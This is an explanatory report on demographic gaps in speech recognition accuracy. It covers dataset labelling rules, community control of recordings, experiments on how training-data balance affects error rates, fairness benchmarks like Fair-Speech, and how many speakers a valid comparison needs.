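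Article 4a does little to help anyone publish a dataset. A company could use it to record the ethnicity of its test speakers, compare error rates and improve its recogniser, but it could not share the ethnicity data with other researchers and would have to delete it afterwards. Each company would have to collect its own data, and outsiders would have no common test set. Anyone who wants to publish ethnicity labels will still have to rely on the GDPR's exceptions, above all explicit consent.

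The law is still changing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, describes the Act as partly applicable, with full effect in 2028. According to DLA Piper, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027. A broader proposal to change the EU's data and privacy rules was still in the legislative process in July 2026.

### Do datasheets help?

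A datasheet is a standard set of questions that a dataset's makers answer and publish with the data. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues wrote 28 questions for speech datasets, to be used alongside an earlier questionnaire for datasets of all kinds. They call the result an augmented datasheet. Several of the questions concern speaker labels:

- how the makers defined groups such as dialects and accents, and how they assigned speakers to them
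- how much of the dataset each group makes up
- whether speakers agreed to the release of information about themselves
- whether the makers removed personal details from the audio, the transcript or both

The questions are most useful before recording starts, when a team can still add an accent question to its registration form and a sentence about publishing the answers to its consent form. For a finished dataset of YouTube audio, the answer to most of the questions would be "unknown". Stating that still helps, because it distinguishes a dataset whose makers don't know the speakers' accents from one whose makers know but haven't published them.

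Standard questions might also discourage teams from copying the structure of earlier datasets without much thought. Someone who had helped to create a dataset told Reid and Williams that the team hadn't thought much about its structure, and had copied that of a well-known speech recognition dataset. A dataset made this way will have no field for age if the original lacks one. Another interviewee complained that every team had its own file format, and wondered why the W3C, which sets technical standards for the web, had not issued guidelines.

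There is little evidence that dataset makers use the augmented datasheet. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues released blank templates and filled in examples for existing datasets themselves, but acknowledged that they could not control how others would use them. As a small indication, two speech papers from 2026, by Pulikodan and colleagues and by Jahani and colleagues, do not cite the datasheet, although the Vaani paper answers many of its questions, including how the dataset's makers chose and checked the speakers. Mozilla also publishes its own datasheet for each language in Common Voice. Some datasets are therefore well documented without the form, but these examples are too few to show how common that is.

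Even a thorough datasheet can't replace speaker labels, since totals don't show which recordings belong to which group.

### Who should control the recordings?

Some communities object that individual speakers' consent is not enough to justify collecting more recordings and labels. They argue that a language belongs to a group, and that an open licence lets anyone use the recordings for any purpose, including ones the group would reject.

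The best-known case is te reo Māori, the Māori language of New Zealand. For decades, schools punished Māori children for speaking it, and Māori organisations have worked since the 1970s to revive it. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north, collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days with help from community groups, and used the recordings to build a speech recogniser.

Te Hiku Media decided not to release the recordings as open data because it feared that large companies would use them to build products and sell the language back to the people who had preserved it. It wrote its own licence, named after kaitiakitanga, the Māori principle of guardianship. Under the licence, Te Hiku Media looks after the data for the community, and anyone who wants to use it must ask permission and show that Māori will benefit.

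The survey of 41 datasets lists Māori as an example of a language missing from open speech data. This gap is partly deliberate, and more recordings exist than an open catalogue would suggest. A campaign to fill the gap without Māori agreement would do what Te Hiku Media wanted to prevent.

One reply is that dataset makers should involve the community from the start, but they would still make the final decision, which is what the objection is about. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues advise them to work with local people when recording vulnerable groups, and to choose the texts carefully. Asking people to read from the Bible or a novel with colonialist themes, for example, could be hurtful in some communities.

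Supporters of open data can point to Catalan, which overtook English in Common Voice with the help of a government-backed campaign. Anyone, including Catalan companies, can use the recordings to build a Catalan recogniser, and researchers anywhere can test it. Outsiders can't do this with a closed collection, and developers who can't get recordings of a language may not support it. Many speakers of small languages also lack the money and engineers that Te Hiku Media had to build their own tools.

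The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because in both an institution that represents the speakers made the choice. Catalan speakers have a government behind their language and little reason to fear that outsiders will take it over. The Māori had more reason for caution, and starting with a closed collection is easier to reverse, since a community can't take back data it has already released.

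Deciding who speaks for a community is harder. Some Māori speakers may want their recordings open, while others would object to any use by a machine. A broadcaster with strong local ties has a good claim to decide, but a ministry or a university may not. With individual consent, it is at least clear who has agreed to what.

A community could also keep its recordings, run a company's recogniser on them using its own computers, and publish the error rates by age, gender and dialect. Outsiders would learn how well the system works without receiving any audio. They would have to trust the results, and somebody would have to pay for the staff and equipment.

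None of these arrangements protects speech that is already online. If a relative uploads a grandmother's story to YouTube under a Creative Commons licence, it can end up in a dataset whether or not she or her community knows. YouTube's terms forbid outsiders to collect its videos automatically, but Longpre and colleagues consider it an open question whether such terms are enforceable.

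## Do gaps in training data make recognition worse for the missing groups?

The question combines two claims. The first is that speech recognisers make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others, which anyone with a labelled test set can check. The second is that they do so because their training data contains too little speech from those groups. Checking this takes either information about the training data, which many companies keep secret, or an experiment that changes only the training data.

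### Which groups have higher error rates?

The best-known evidence comes from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020). The study tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black Americans from the Corpus of Regional African American Language and 42 white Americans from Voices of California. To make the groups comparable, the researchers cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds, then matched 2,141 snippets from each group by length and by the speaker's age and gender.

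The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. All five recognisers had a large gap. Microsoft's, the most accurate, had error rates of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's, the least accurate, had 45% and 23%. More than half the words were wrong in the transcripts of 23% of the Black speakers' snippets, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

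Because the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California, some of the gap in error rates could be regional. To test this, a linguist counted features of African American Vernacular English in 150 snippets. Speakers in Princeville, North Carolina, used the most features per word and had a median error rate of 38%. Speakers in Rochester, New York, used the fewest and had a median of 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. Error rates therefore seem to rise with use of the dialect.

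Those five recognisers are now out of date, but newer ones have similar problems. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recognisers on about 16,400 recordings from Common Voice 24 and 26,470 from Fair-Speech, Meta's set of voice commands. One, Wav2Vec2, turns sound directly into letters. Three are versions of Whisper, which has learned from its training transcripts which words tend to follow each other. The other five pass the audio to a large language model already trained on huge amounts of text. Since most of that text is standard written English, such a model might handle other varieties worse.

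The table gives error rates on Fair-Speech for six of the nine. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Recogniser | Uses a large language model | Asian speakers | Black speakers | White speakers | Black ÷ white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | No | 28.7% | 41.6% | 26.3% | 1.6 |
| Whisper-small | No | 4.6% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 1.8 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | No | 3.3% | 10.2% | 9.4% | 1.1 |
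| Granite-Speech-8B | Yes | 6.1% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 1.6 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | Yes | 3.4% | 11.7% | 4.9% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Yes | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.8% | 3.0 |

All nine recognisers had their highest error rate on Black speakers' commands. Gender may explain part of this, because all nine also made more errors for men, and men recorded most of those commands.

Whether large language models widen racial gaps in speech recognition depends on how the gap is measured. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that they do not, based on dividing the highest error rate of any ethnic group by the lowest. This gives 2.3 for Granite-Speech-8B and 3.1 for Whisper-large-v3, but Whisper's lowest rate is for Asian speakers. When only Black and white speakers are compared, three of the five recognisers with a large language model have a bigger ratio than any version of Whisper. Recognisers with smaller ratios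 can also serve Black speakers worse. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B has one of the largest ratios but makes the fewest errors for Black speakers of the nine recognisers.

Recognition accuracy also still varies by accent. On Common Voice, all nine recognisers had their highest error rates on Indian and southern African accents. Even Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which had the smallest accent gap, had an error rate of 8.0% for southern African accents and 4.4% for Australian ones.

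Gender gaps are much less consistent. The same nine recognisers had nearly equal error rates for women and men on Common Voice, but made between 33% and 142% more errors for men on Fair-Speech. In *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T in 19 languages and found that whether women or men had more errors depended on the language, the dataset and the recogniser. On average, both recognisers did better with women on two of the three datasets.

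They also looked at how often each group would get an unusable transcript. If a transcript is unusable when its error rate is above 20%, Whisper would fail on 40% of women's recordings and half of men's in Arabic, but equally often for both in Dutch. Speakers who chose "other" as their gender in Common Voice often had higher error rates than men, for example 37% higher with Whisper in German. In some languages there was no difference, and each comparison used 86 recordings or fewer.

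### Do groups with less training data have more errors?

The simplest way to test the second claim is to train a recogniser on a dataset with known imbalances and compare its error rates across groups. Garnerin and colleagues did this in 2019 with their French broadcasts, in which women had 22.6% of the speech time. On another 70 hours of broadcasts, the recogniser's average error rate was 42.9% for women and 34.3% for men.

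The shortage of female speech in the training data does not seem to fully explain this result. Among prominent speakers, mostly presenters and other professionals, women and men had the same median error rate (21%). Only occasional speakers had a significant gap, with average error rates of 49.0% for women and 38.6% for men. Yet in the training data, women had 21% of the speaking time among prominent speakers and 25% among occasional ones. If women's share of the training data were the whole explanation, both groups should have had a gap.

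Garnerin and colleagues suggest that the amount of speech per person matters, because their recogniser adapted to each speaker and had more speech from prominent ones. Prominent speakers are also used to speaking clearly. The test recordings included debates and entertainment with a lot of spontaneous talk, whereas the training data was nearly all prepared speech. The researchers trained only one recogniser, so the study cannot show how well a recogniser trained on a balanced dataset would have recognised women's speech.

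*Lahjoita puhetta* (Moisio, Porjazovski and colleagues, 2022) describes a Finnish campaign in which more than 20,000 people donated about 3,600 hours of everyday speech. Here men were the underrepresented group, as women donated over three times as much speech. A recogniser trained on a 100-hour sample had an error rate of 31.8% for men and 24.1% for women.

In both France and Finland, the gender with less training data had more errors (women in France, men in Finland), as we would expect if missing data causes errors. But Finnish men might have had more errors even with equal data, because the Finnish recordings are spontaneous. Koenecke and colleagues cite earlier research in which recognisers did somewhat worse with men in conversation, probably because men used more informal, shortened pronunciations and hesitated more.

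Moisio and colleagues also calculated the correlation between a group's hours of training data and its error rate. A value of −1 means error rates fall in a perfectly straight line as the hours increase, and 0 means there is no straight-line trend.

| Groups compared by | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Topic of the recording | −0.829 |
| Age | −0.685 |
| Gender | −0.618 |
| Dialect | −0.267 |
| Device (phone or computer) | +1 |

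The correlation for devices is based on only two groups, so it doesn't show that more data causes more errors. Two points always lie on a straight line, which makes their correlation +1 or −1 unless the groups are equal on one of the measures. The other correlations are also unreliable because each is based on a few groups, not on thousands of speakers. The gender correlation must include at least one category besides women and men, perhaps people who left the question blank, because women and men alone would have given −1.

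The correlation for age mixes two causes, because children under 11 and people over 80 donated relatively little speech and their voices are also harder to recognise. Moisio and colleagues make the same point about young children and suggest that it could apply to non-native speakers, whose error rate was 31.0%.

The evidence that more data means fewer errors is weakest for dialect. The two largest dialect groups each supplied about a quarter of the speech, but their error rates were 26.0% and 25.1%, barely better than the overall 26.1%. Perhaps Finnish dialects are similar enough that a recogniser can learn most of one from the others.

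### What happens when researchers change the training data?

Experiments avoid many of these problems. In *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data*, Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2021) trained the same kind of recogniser on different selections of LibriSpeech audiobooks. Three selections had 3,816 books each, with women reading 30%, 50% or 70% of them. Two smaller selections had readers of only one gender. They tested each recogniser on 87 books read by 40 other people.

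| Books read by women | Books read by men | WER for women | WER for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,671 | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| 1,145 | 2,671 | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| 1,908 | 1,908 | 11.0% | 9.1% |
| 2,671 | 1,145 | 9.6% | 8.3% |
| 2,671 | 0 | 10.9% | 12.7% |

The first two rows have the same number of books by men. Adding 1,145 books by women to a men-only dataset lowered the error rate by 3.8 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. In the last two rows, adding 1,145 books by men to a women-only dataset lowered the error rate by 4.4 points for men and 1.3 for women. In both cases, the error rate fell at least three times as much for the missing group as for the other group.

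The proportions matter far less in the middle of the table. When men's share of the books fell from 70% to 30%, their error rate stayed at 8.3%. Women's error rate fell from 10.9% to 9.6% as their share rose from 30% to 70%, but it remained above men's throughout, including when each group had the same number of books. Of the three selections, only the one with 30% women had a statistically significant gender gap.

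The choice of readers mattered more. Garnerin and colleagues made two more selections with equal numbers of books read by women and men, changing only which readers were included. The average error rate was 9.3% with one and 7.7% with the other, a statistically significant difference about as large as the gap between women and men. Retraining on the same books with a different random starting point made no significant difference. Any single row of the table is therefore weak evidence on its own, though the two comparisons with single-gender datasets agree with each other and show much larger effects.

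The experiment covers only audiobooks, and its test readers came from the "clean" portion of LibriSpeech, which leaves out the readers whose speech was recognized with the most errors. The results may not apply to accents, which can differ from each other more than women's and men's reading voices do.

For accents, the closest equivalent is a Google experiment described in *Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition* (2024). Kim, Lu and colleagues took a recogniser trained on LibriSpeech and trained it further on different selections of YouTube speech with similar numbers of utterances. They used an accent classifier to find or remove Indian-accented speech. All the selections also included some US-accented speech from Common Voice to keep the recogniser from getting worse at US accents.

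| Additional YouTube speech | WER for Indian accents |
|---|---|
| None (LibriSpeech only) | 36.8% |
| Indian accents removed | 16.2% |
| Random selection | 15.2% |
| Indian accents selected | 13.7% |

The three YouTube selections differ mainly in how much Indian-accented speech they contain, and the error rate falls as the amount rises. This is good evidence that having too little speech in an accent in the training data causes errors. The additional Indian-accented speech did not make recognition worse for US speakers, whose error rate stayed at about 12%.

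But by far the largest improvement, from 36.8% to 16.2%, came without any deliberately chosen Indian speech. Some of it probably reflects the variety of voices and recording conditions on YouTube. Some may come from the Common Voice recordings, since the test used the same dataset. The classifier will also have missed some Indian speakers, so the "removed" selection probably still contained some. LibriSpeech has few accents and only one kind of speech, and having only one kind of speech seems to have harmed recognition of Indian speakers more than the lack of accents did.

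In *Accented Speech Recognition*, another Google team (Aksënova, Chen and colleagues, 2022) added only about 45 hours of accented speech, from several public datasets, to the last stage of training, without replacing any existing data. The error rate on accented speech fell from 28.8% to 20.4%, while the rate on ordinary short voice queries stayed at 6.7%. Forty-five hours is a realistic target for many accents. However, the team didn't compare the result with adding 45 hours of other speech, and it describes the added recordings as similar in kind to the test recordings. The recogniser may therefore have learned the topics or recording conditions of those datasets as well as the accents.

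### What else could cause the gaps?

One rival explanation is that the groups use different words and grammar. Koenecke and colleagues tested this by checking the recognisers' vocabularies, and at least 98% of the words in both groups' speech were in all five. They also used publicly available language models to measure how predictable the sentences were. "He a pastor" was much less predictable than "he's a pastor", but on average Black speakers' sentences were more predictable than white speakers', partly because the Black speakers used fewer different words.

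Finally, the researchers found 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. Microsoft's error rate on these phrases was 13% for Black speakers and 7% for white speakers, and Apple's was 28% and 12%. This is strong evidence that the recognisers struggled with the sound of the speech, including its rhythm and pitch, but it doesn't show why. The researchers call a shortage of training audio from Black speakers the "likely cause", but nobody outside the five companies could check how much each had used.

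Fair-Speech might also control for vocabulary by having all speakers read the same sentences. Ginjala and colleagues write that it does, but Veliche and colleagues, who made the dataset, say only that speakers recorded themselves saying voice commands.

Differences in speaking style can also cause error rates to differ between groups. In the study by Koenecke and colleagues, the average error rate was 41% for Black men and 30% for Black women, and the men also used more dialect features per word. The rates for white men and women were much closer, at 21% and 17%. A recogniser trained on recordings of careful reading will make more errors on whichever group speaks less formally in the test, even if its training data contains equal amounts of speech from both.

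Poor recordings can also make recognition worse for a group. The error rate was 24.6% for Finnish speakers who used a phone and 27.3% for those who used a computer, probably because the phones had better microphones. If one age group had mostly used computers, it would have seemed harder to recognise. The Princeville interviews, which had the highest error rates among the Black speakers, were recorded on cassette in 2004, whereas the others were recorded digitally. Lin and colleagues report that the compression used for telephone calls degrades women's voices more than men's, so training on more recordings of women made with good microphones might not fix the problem.

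Noise can also affect some accents more than others. When Ginjala and colleagues added moderate background noise, the error rate of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B for Indian accents rose from 7.8% to 11.3%, while the rate for Canadian accents fell slightly. Testing only on clean recordings would have made this recogniser look fairer than it is with background noise.

Human transcripts can also create a gap in measured error rates. Colloquial Finnish has no fixed spelling, and when Moisio and colleagues gave the same hour of speech to four transcription companies, each pair of companies disagreed on 14% to 21% of the words. One company often wrote the standard spelling instead of what the person had said. A recogniser trained on standard spellings would seem to make errors wherever the test transcripts used colloquial ones, and people with the most colloquial speech would have the most false errors. Koenecke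 and colleagues avoided a similar problem by changing "aks" to "ask" in the human transcripts, because no recogniser writes "aks".

### Are some voices harder to recognise whatever the training data?

Some speech might remain hard to recognise even with plenty of training data. In *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*, Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) looked for this in individual speech sounds, such as the "s" in "sun". A recogniser represents each sound as a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point on a map. Ideally, the points for "s" are close together and far from the points for "f".

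A group's sounds might form a tight cluster in an unexpected place on this map, as when speakers consistently pronounce a sound differently. Extra training on that group should then improve recognition, because the software can learn the new location. The sounds might instead be centered in the expected place but scattered so widely that some land among other sounds, and learning a new location wouldn't help with that.

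Herron and colleagues took six existing speech models and trained a simple classifier to identify each sound from the model's internal representation of it. They trained it either on speakers from one group or on a balanced mixture with the same total number of speakers. The recordings were voice commands from 951 Americans.

Training the classifier only on children did not help any group, including children, and training it only on African American speakers did not help African American speakers. Asian and Latino speakers gained slightly from training on their own group. In the later stages of the models, where they recognise sounds best, the same groups did worst regardless of which speakers the classifier was trained on. Children's and African American speakers' sounds were also more scattered than those of adults and white speakers.

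This suggests that a late correction with balanced data will do little for some groups. Training data may still matter, because the experiment changed only the simple classifier. Three of the six models had already been trained on LibriVox audiobooks, and a model trained on hardly any children's voices may scatter their sounds for that reason. Herron and colleagues mention earlier work in which models trained without English had the same weaknesses with English speakers. That favours the idea that some voices are inherently harder, though those models may also have been trained on few children's voices. The result for ethnicity is the least certain, since only 98 of the speakers had an ethnicity label.

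Pitch, loudness and speaking speed explain little of the gender gap in speech recognition. Attanasio and colleagues measured these features in 19 languages and found that they usually differed between women and men, but the differences explained on average 24% of the variation in the gender gap between languages. Word choice explained even less of the variation in error rates.

Across the 19 languages studied, the more easily a classifier could distinguish women's speech from men's using Whisper's internal representations, the better Whisper tended to perform for women relative to men. The correlation was −0.65, which doesn't establish causation. The researchers couldn't compare the gaps with the amount of female speech in each language's training data because neither OpenAI nor Meta had released that information.

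### Can the design of a recogniser cause a gap?

Whisper's errors with Indian accents are the clearest case. Ginjala and colleagues compared three sizes of Whisper on 511 Indian-accented recordings from Common Voice:

| Version | Total WER | Inserted words | All other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 17.6% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| Medium | 13.2% | 1.5% | 11.7% |
| Large-v3 | 19.0% | 9.6% | 9.4% |

On the Indian recordings, the largest version was the best at recognising the words people had said, but it added many that they hadn't. It transcribed "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens", and it sometimes repeated a phrase over and over. Its rate of inserted words was below 1% for US and Canadian accents. The five recognisers with a large language model inserted far fewer words than it did on the Indian recordings.

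A shortage of Indian speech in the training data could lower the largest version's confidence in its transcriptions and so make it more likely to add words that no one said. But the shortage alone can't easily explain why it did worse than the medium version even though it got more of the spoken words right. How a recogniser produces text when its confidence is low must also matter.

Pauses can cause similar failures. Inserting a silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length more than quadrupled Whisper-small's error rate for African accents but hardly changed its rate for Canadian accents. With longer silences, Whisper-large-v3 did better than before on Indian accents and much worse on English accents. The speakers and training data were the same each time, so the changes in the gap between accents came from the silence and how Whisper handles it.

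Age gaps also depend on the recogniser. On Fair-Speech, people aged 46 to 65 had the highest error rate of any age group with Whisper-medium (11.8%) and the lowest with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (2.8%), so their voices can't be inherently harder to recognise. Either design or training data could explain the difference between recognisers. Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the two, because each family of recognisers was trained on different data.

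### When does balancing the data help?

Adding speech from a missing group helps most when the training data has almost none of it. The LibriSpeech experiment and the two Google experiments support this for gender and accents. For accents, the benefit is likely to be greatest when people consistently pronounce certain sounds in a way that the training data lacks, because the recogniser can learn such a pattern from a modest number of hours of speech.

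Equal shares are a poor target. In the LibriSpeech experiment, raising the share of women from zero to 30% made a large difference, but raising it from 30% to 50% made none. An accent with 5% of a 50,000-hour dataset has 2,500 hours, which may be plenty, but the same share of a 20-hour dataset is one hour, which is unlikely to be enough. Developers should therefore look at a group's total hours and number of speakers before its percentage.

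Adding speech is also safer than deleting it. Balancing a dataset by deleting recordings of the majority removes useful training material, and may remove some of the variety that helps everyone. In both Google experiments, adding accented speech did not measurably worsen recognition for other speakers.

The new recordings need to resemble the speech that the recogniser will meet. Aksënova and colleagues gave a recogniser a preliminary round of training on untranscribed audio and then measured its errors on interviews with Black Americans:

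| Preliminary training | Atlanta | Washington, DC | Princeville |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 16.6% | 24.7% |
| Audiobooks | 16.8% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| YouTube | 14.2% | 15.3% | 20.1% |

Audiobooks made little difference in Atlanta and brought no improvement in Washington. YouTube speech, which is more varied and spontaneous, helped in all three places, but Princeville still had the most errors. In a separate experiment, the team added about 100,000 hours of synthetic speech to the preliminary training. Errors fell slightly in Atlanta and Washington and rose slightly in Princeville, where people use the most dialect features. The synthesiser was trained on audiobooks, so the new sentences it supplied probably contained no new pronunciations.

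More training data does little to fix errors caused by bad microphones, inconsistent transcripts or a recogniser that outputs words during pauses. It may be needed to recognise children's speech well, but it may not be enough because their speech varies so much.

None of these experiments varied the amount of African American speech in a recogniser's main training data, although Black Americans' higher error rates are the best documented of any group's. Testing this would require training the same recogniser with different amounts of this speech, and repeating the training for each amount with several different sets of speakers. Without this repetition, researchers could mistake the effect of a lucky choice of speakers for the effect of more data.

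## What can a fairness test show with the labels that exist?

A test set without speaker labels can show how many errors a recogniser makes, but not which groups' speech it gets wrong most often. The overall word error rate (WER) is the average of the groups' WERs, weighted by the number of words each group speaks. If local speakers supply 80% of the words and have a WER of 8%, and migrants supply the other 20% and have a WER of 18%, the overall WER is 10%. It would also be 10% if both groups had a WER of 10%, and an evaluator cannot tell the two cases apart without labels.

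As a partial remedy, Aksënova and colleagues mention reporting the median error rate across utterances and the error rate exceeded by the worst tenth of utterances. These figures show whether some utterances are recognised badly, but the cause could be an accent, a cheap microphone or a difficult name. Training can sometimes be done without labels. Meta AI's *Improving fairness and robustness in speech recognition* (2023) describes a method that sorts training recordings by how they sound, using no information about the speakers. Meta still had to test the method on labelled recordings to find out whether it helped each group.

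### Three datasets made for comparing groups

Meta AI's *A new resource to help measure fairness in AI speech recognition systems* points out that earlier datasets each had only some of the labels, for example gender but not age. Three English datasets tried to do better:

| | Artie Bias Corpus (2020) | Casual Conversations transcripts (2021) | Fair-Speech (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of speech | Read sentences | Spontaneous conversation | Voice commands in the speaker's own words |
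| Amount | 1,712 clips, 2.4 hours | 573 hours from the main speakers | 26,471 commands, about 54 hours |
| Speakers | Not reported | 3,011 | 593 |
| Self-reported labels | Gender, age, accent | Gender, age | Gender, age, ethnicity, first language, income |
| Labels judged by others | None | Skin tone | None |

For *Artie Bias Corpus* (2020), Meyer, Rauchenstein and colleagues started with 1,903 clips from the test portion of Common Voice English, all from volunteers who had given at least one label. They listened to the clips again, discarded those with wrong transcripts or children's voices, and kept 1,712. Men recorded 84% of these. The accent label is blank for 562 clips, and the most common accents are those of the United States (558), India (264) and England (131). Every other accent has fewer than 50 clips, and Wales has three.

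The corpus can therefore support a comparison of American and Indian accents, but hardly any other. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too small to detect a real gap. They could not check the labels, and suspect that many speakers with non-native accents chose "other" or left the field empty.

Facebook made Casual Conversations, a set of videos of paid participants in the United States, to test image and audio software. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Casual Conversations Dataset Transcriptions*, added transcripts of all 846 hours. Only 573 of these hours are usable for comparisons, because the labels describe the person being interviewed and not the interviewer. Women supplied 312 hours, men supplied 249 hours, and people who gave their gender as "other" supplied 12 minutes.

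The first Casual Conversations dataset has no labels for accent or ethnicity, so the Facebook team reported error rates by skin tone instead. Porgali, Albiero and colleagues recorded Casual Conversations v2 in seven countries and added self-reported labels for disability and for language or dialect.

Fair-Speech has the most detailed labels of the three. Besides the five in the table, Meta AI lists education, which the dataset's paper does not analyse. Nobody in the dataset is under 18 or over 65, so it cannot be used to test how well a system recognises speakers of those ages. It also excludes speakers from Illinois, Texas and Washington, possibly because all three states have laws on biometric data.

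Herron, Richard and colleagues give the size of Fair-Speech as 56 hours, which is probably based on an earlier count of its commands. Meta reports an average command length of 7.42 seconds, so the current 26,471 commands last about 54.6 hours. Meta's 2023 announcement counted 27,055 commands from 595 people, which would last 55.8 hours at the same average length.

### Did the Fair-Speech speakers read aloud?

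Ginjala and colleagues write that all the speakers in Fair-Speech read the same sentences, and conclude that any difference in error rates must come from the sound of the speech or from the recogniser. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) say in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* that the speakers were not reading.

The original paper shows that Herron and colleagues are right. The speech is elicited but unscripted. Veliche and colleagues gave participants broad prompts, such as asking how they would search for a song or arrange to meet friends, and the participants made up their own commands. The researchers chose not to have participants read from a script because people pause differently when they read and may mispronounce unfamiliar names.

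Ginjala and colleagues suggested that gender gaps were larger on Fair-Speech than on Common Voice because identical prompts had exposed differences in the sound of women's and men's voices. But the commands in Fair-Speech were not identical. One person may have asked for a song by a famous singer and another for a song with a title in Tagalog, so differences in what women and men said could also have contributed.

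### How many speakers does a comparison need?

People in the same group can have very different error rates, so a group's average depends on who happened to take part. The usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × standard deviation between speakers ÷ √(number of speakers)

If error rates vary between speakers with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, ten speakers give a margin of 1.96 × 8 ÷ √10, or about 5 points. A measured rate of 15% could then easily come from a group whose true rate is 10% or 20%. With 200 speakers, the margin is 1.1 points. The margin for the difference between two groups of equal size is about 1.4 times as large:

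| Speakers in each group | Margin for one group's average | Margin for the difference between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±5.0 points | ±7.0 points |
| 50 | ±2.2 points | ±3.1 points |
| 200 | ±1.1 points | ±1.6 points |

Recording more speech from the same people narrows the margin only up to a point. If a person's error rate also varies from one command to the next, with a standard deviation of 20 points, ten speakers with five commands each give a margin of 7.4 points. With 100 commands each, the margin falls to 5.1. Even unlimited recordings would not bring it below 5.0, because there would still be only ten people.

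Herron and colleagues turn the calculation round to find how many speakers a test needs:

speakers per group = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (gap)²

Here z₁ depends on how often the researcher will accept reporting a gap that does not exist, and z₂ on how often the test should detect a real one. For a gap of 10 points, a standard deviation of 15 points, 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detection, they calculate about 35 speakers per group. That figure is correct for the more common two-sided test, which looks for a gap in either direction. However, they describe the test as one-sided, meaning that the researcher has decided in advance which group should do worse, and a one-sided test needs only 28. Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of speakers, to about 140 per group for the two-sided test.

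Many studies count utterances instead of speakers, which makes their results look more certain than they are. *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (Liu, Veliche and Peng, 2021) shows this with LibriSpeech's two test sets, which have 40 and 33 speakers. A standard analysis found that men had 14% fewer errors than women in the "clean" set and 34% more in the "other" set, and both differences were statistically significant.

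The three researchers then modelled the expected number of errors as the number of words multiplied by an error rate for the group and a factor for the individual speaker. The estimated gaps hardly changed, but the margins of error widened so much that neither gap was significant. The test sets had too few speakers to show whether the recogniser favoured women or men.

They also simulated two groups with the same true error rate, each with 100 speakers and 5,000 utterances. When error rates varied a lot between speakers, the standard analysis showed a significant gap in 42.6% of runs, although a sound method should do so in only 5%. The model with a factor for each speaker did so in 5.2%.

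The Facebook team avoided the problem in Casual Conversations by repeatedly sampling people at random. Ginjala and colleagues sampled utterances instead, so their margins of error for Fair-Speech are probably too narrow. For example, the dataset's 749 utterances from Middle Eastern and North African speakers came from only 17 people.

### Which average?

Herron and colleagues recommend calculating an error rate for each speaker first and then averaging those rates. In a group of ten people, for example, nine might record ten clips each and have an error rate of 10%, while the tenth records 910 clips and has a rate of 40%. If the clips are equally long, the group's error rate is 37.3% when every clip counts equally and 13% when every speaker does. The 13% figure describes the group better, because the 37.3% figure mostly reflects the one person who recorded 91% of the clips.

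Allowing for differences between individual speakers can change a test's result. Veliche and colleagues report that one of Meta's recognisers had nearly equal error rates for native and non-native English speakers, at 4.66% and 4.71%. After allowing for individual differences, they estimated that the rate for non-native speakers was 18% lower, a statistically significant difference. A few non-native speakers with many errors could explain why the first comparison showed almost no gap.

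Herron and colleagues also suggest leaving out speakers with extreme error rates. Some people in Fair-Speech had average error rates above 100%, which may reflect a fault in the recording or a recogniser stuck in a loop. But a fairness test should detect when a recogniser fails completely for certain people. If most of those people belong to one group, removing them hides the problem. It would be safer to publish the results both with and without them.

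Two published tests of Whisper-small on Fair-Speech show how far results can diverge even when the labels are the same:

| Test of Whisper-small | Black speakers | White speakers | Black ÷ white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veliche and colleagues | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.8 |
| Ginjala and colleagues | 18.6% | 10.5% | 1.8 |

The papers do not explain the difference, which is almost entirely in the rate for white speakers. The teams may have used different settings or standardized the text differently. Ginjala and colleagues' margin for white speakers is also unusually wide for so many utterances, which suggests that a few recordings with very many errors raised the average. Anyone who quotes a racial gap for this recogniser should therefore state which test it comes from.

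### What happens when labels are combined?

Separate results for women and for Black speakers can hide a problem that affects Black women in particular, or exaggerate one that affects only Black men. Herron and colleagues cite research on Dutch in which the gender gap was smallest among children and the age gap was largest among women. Results by gender or age alone would not have shown either pattern.

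The difficulty is that each additional label divides the speakers into smaller groups. Fair-Speech has two genders, seven ethnic categories and four age bands, which makes 2 × 7 × 4 = 56 combinations. With 593 speakers, that is an average of 10.6 per combination, but some ethnic categories have far fewer:

| Ethnic category | Speakers | Average per combination of gender and age | Margin of error |
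|---|---|---|---|
| Black or African American | 180 | 22.5 | ±3.3 points |
| White | 124 | 15.5 | ±4.0 points |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 105 | 13.1 | ±4.3 points |
| Asian | 82 | 10.3 | ±4.9 points |
| Hispanic or Latino | 63 | 7.9 | ±5.6 points |
| Pacific Islander | 22 | 2.8 | ±9.5 points |
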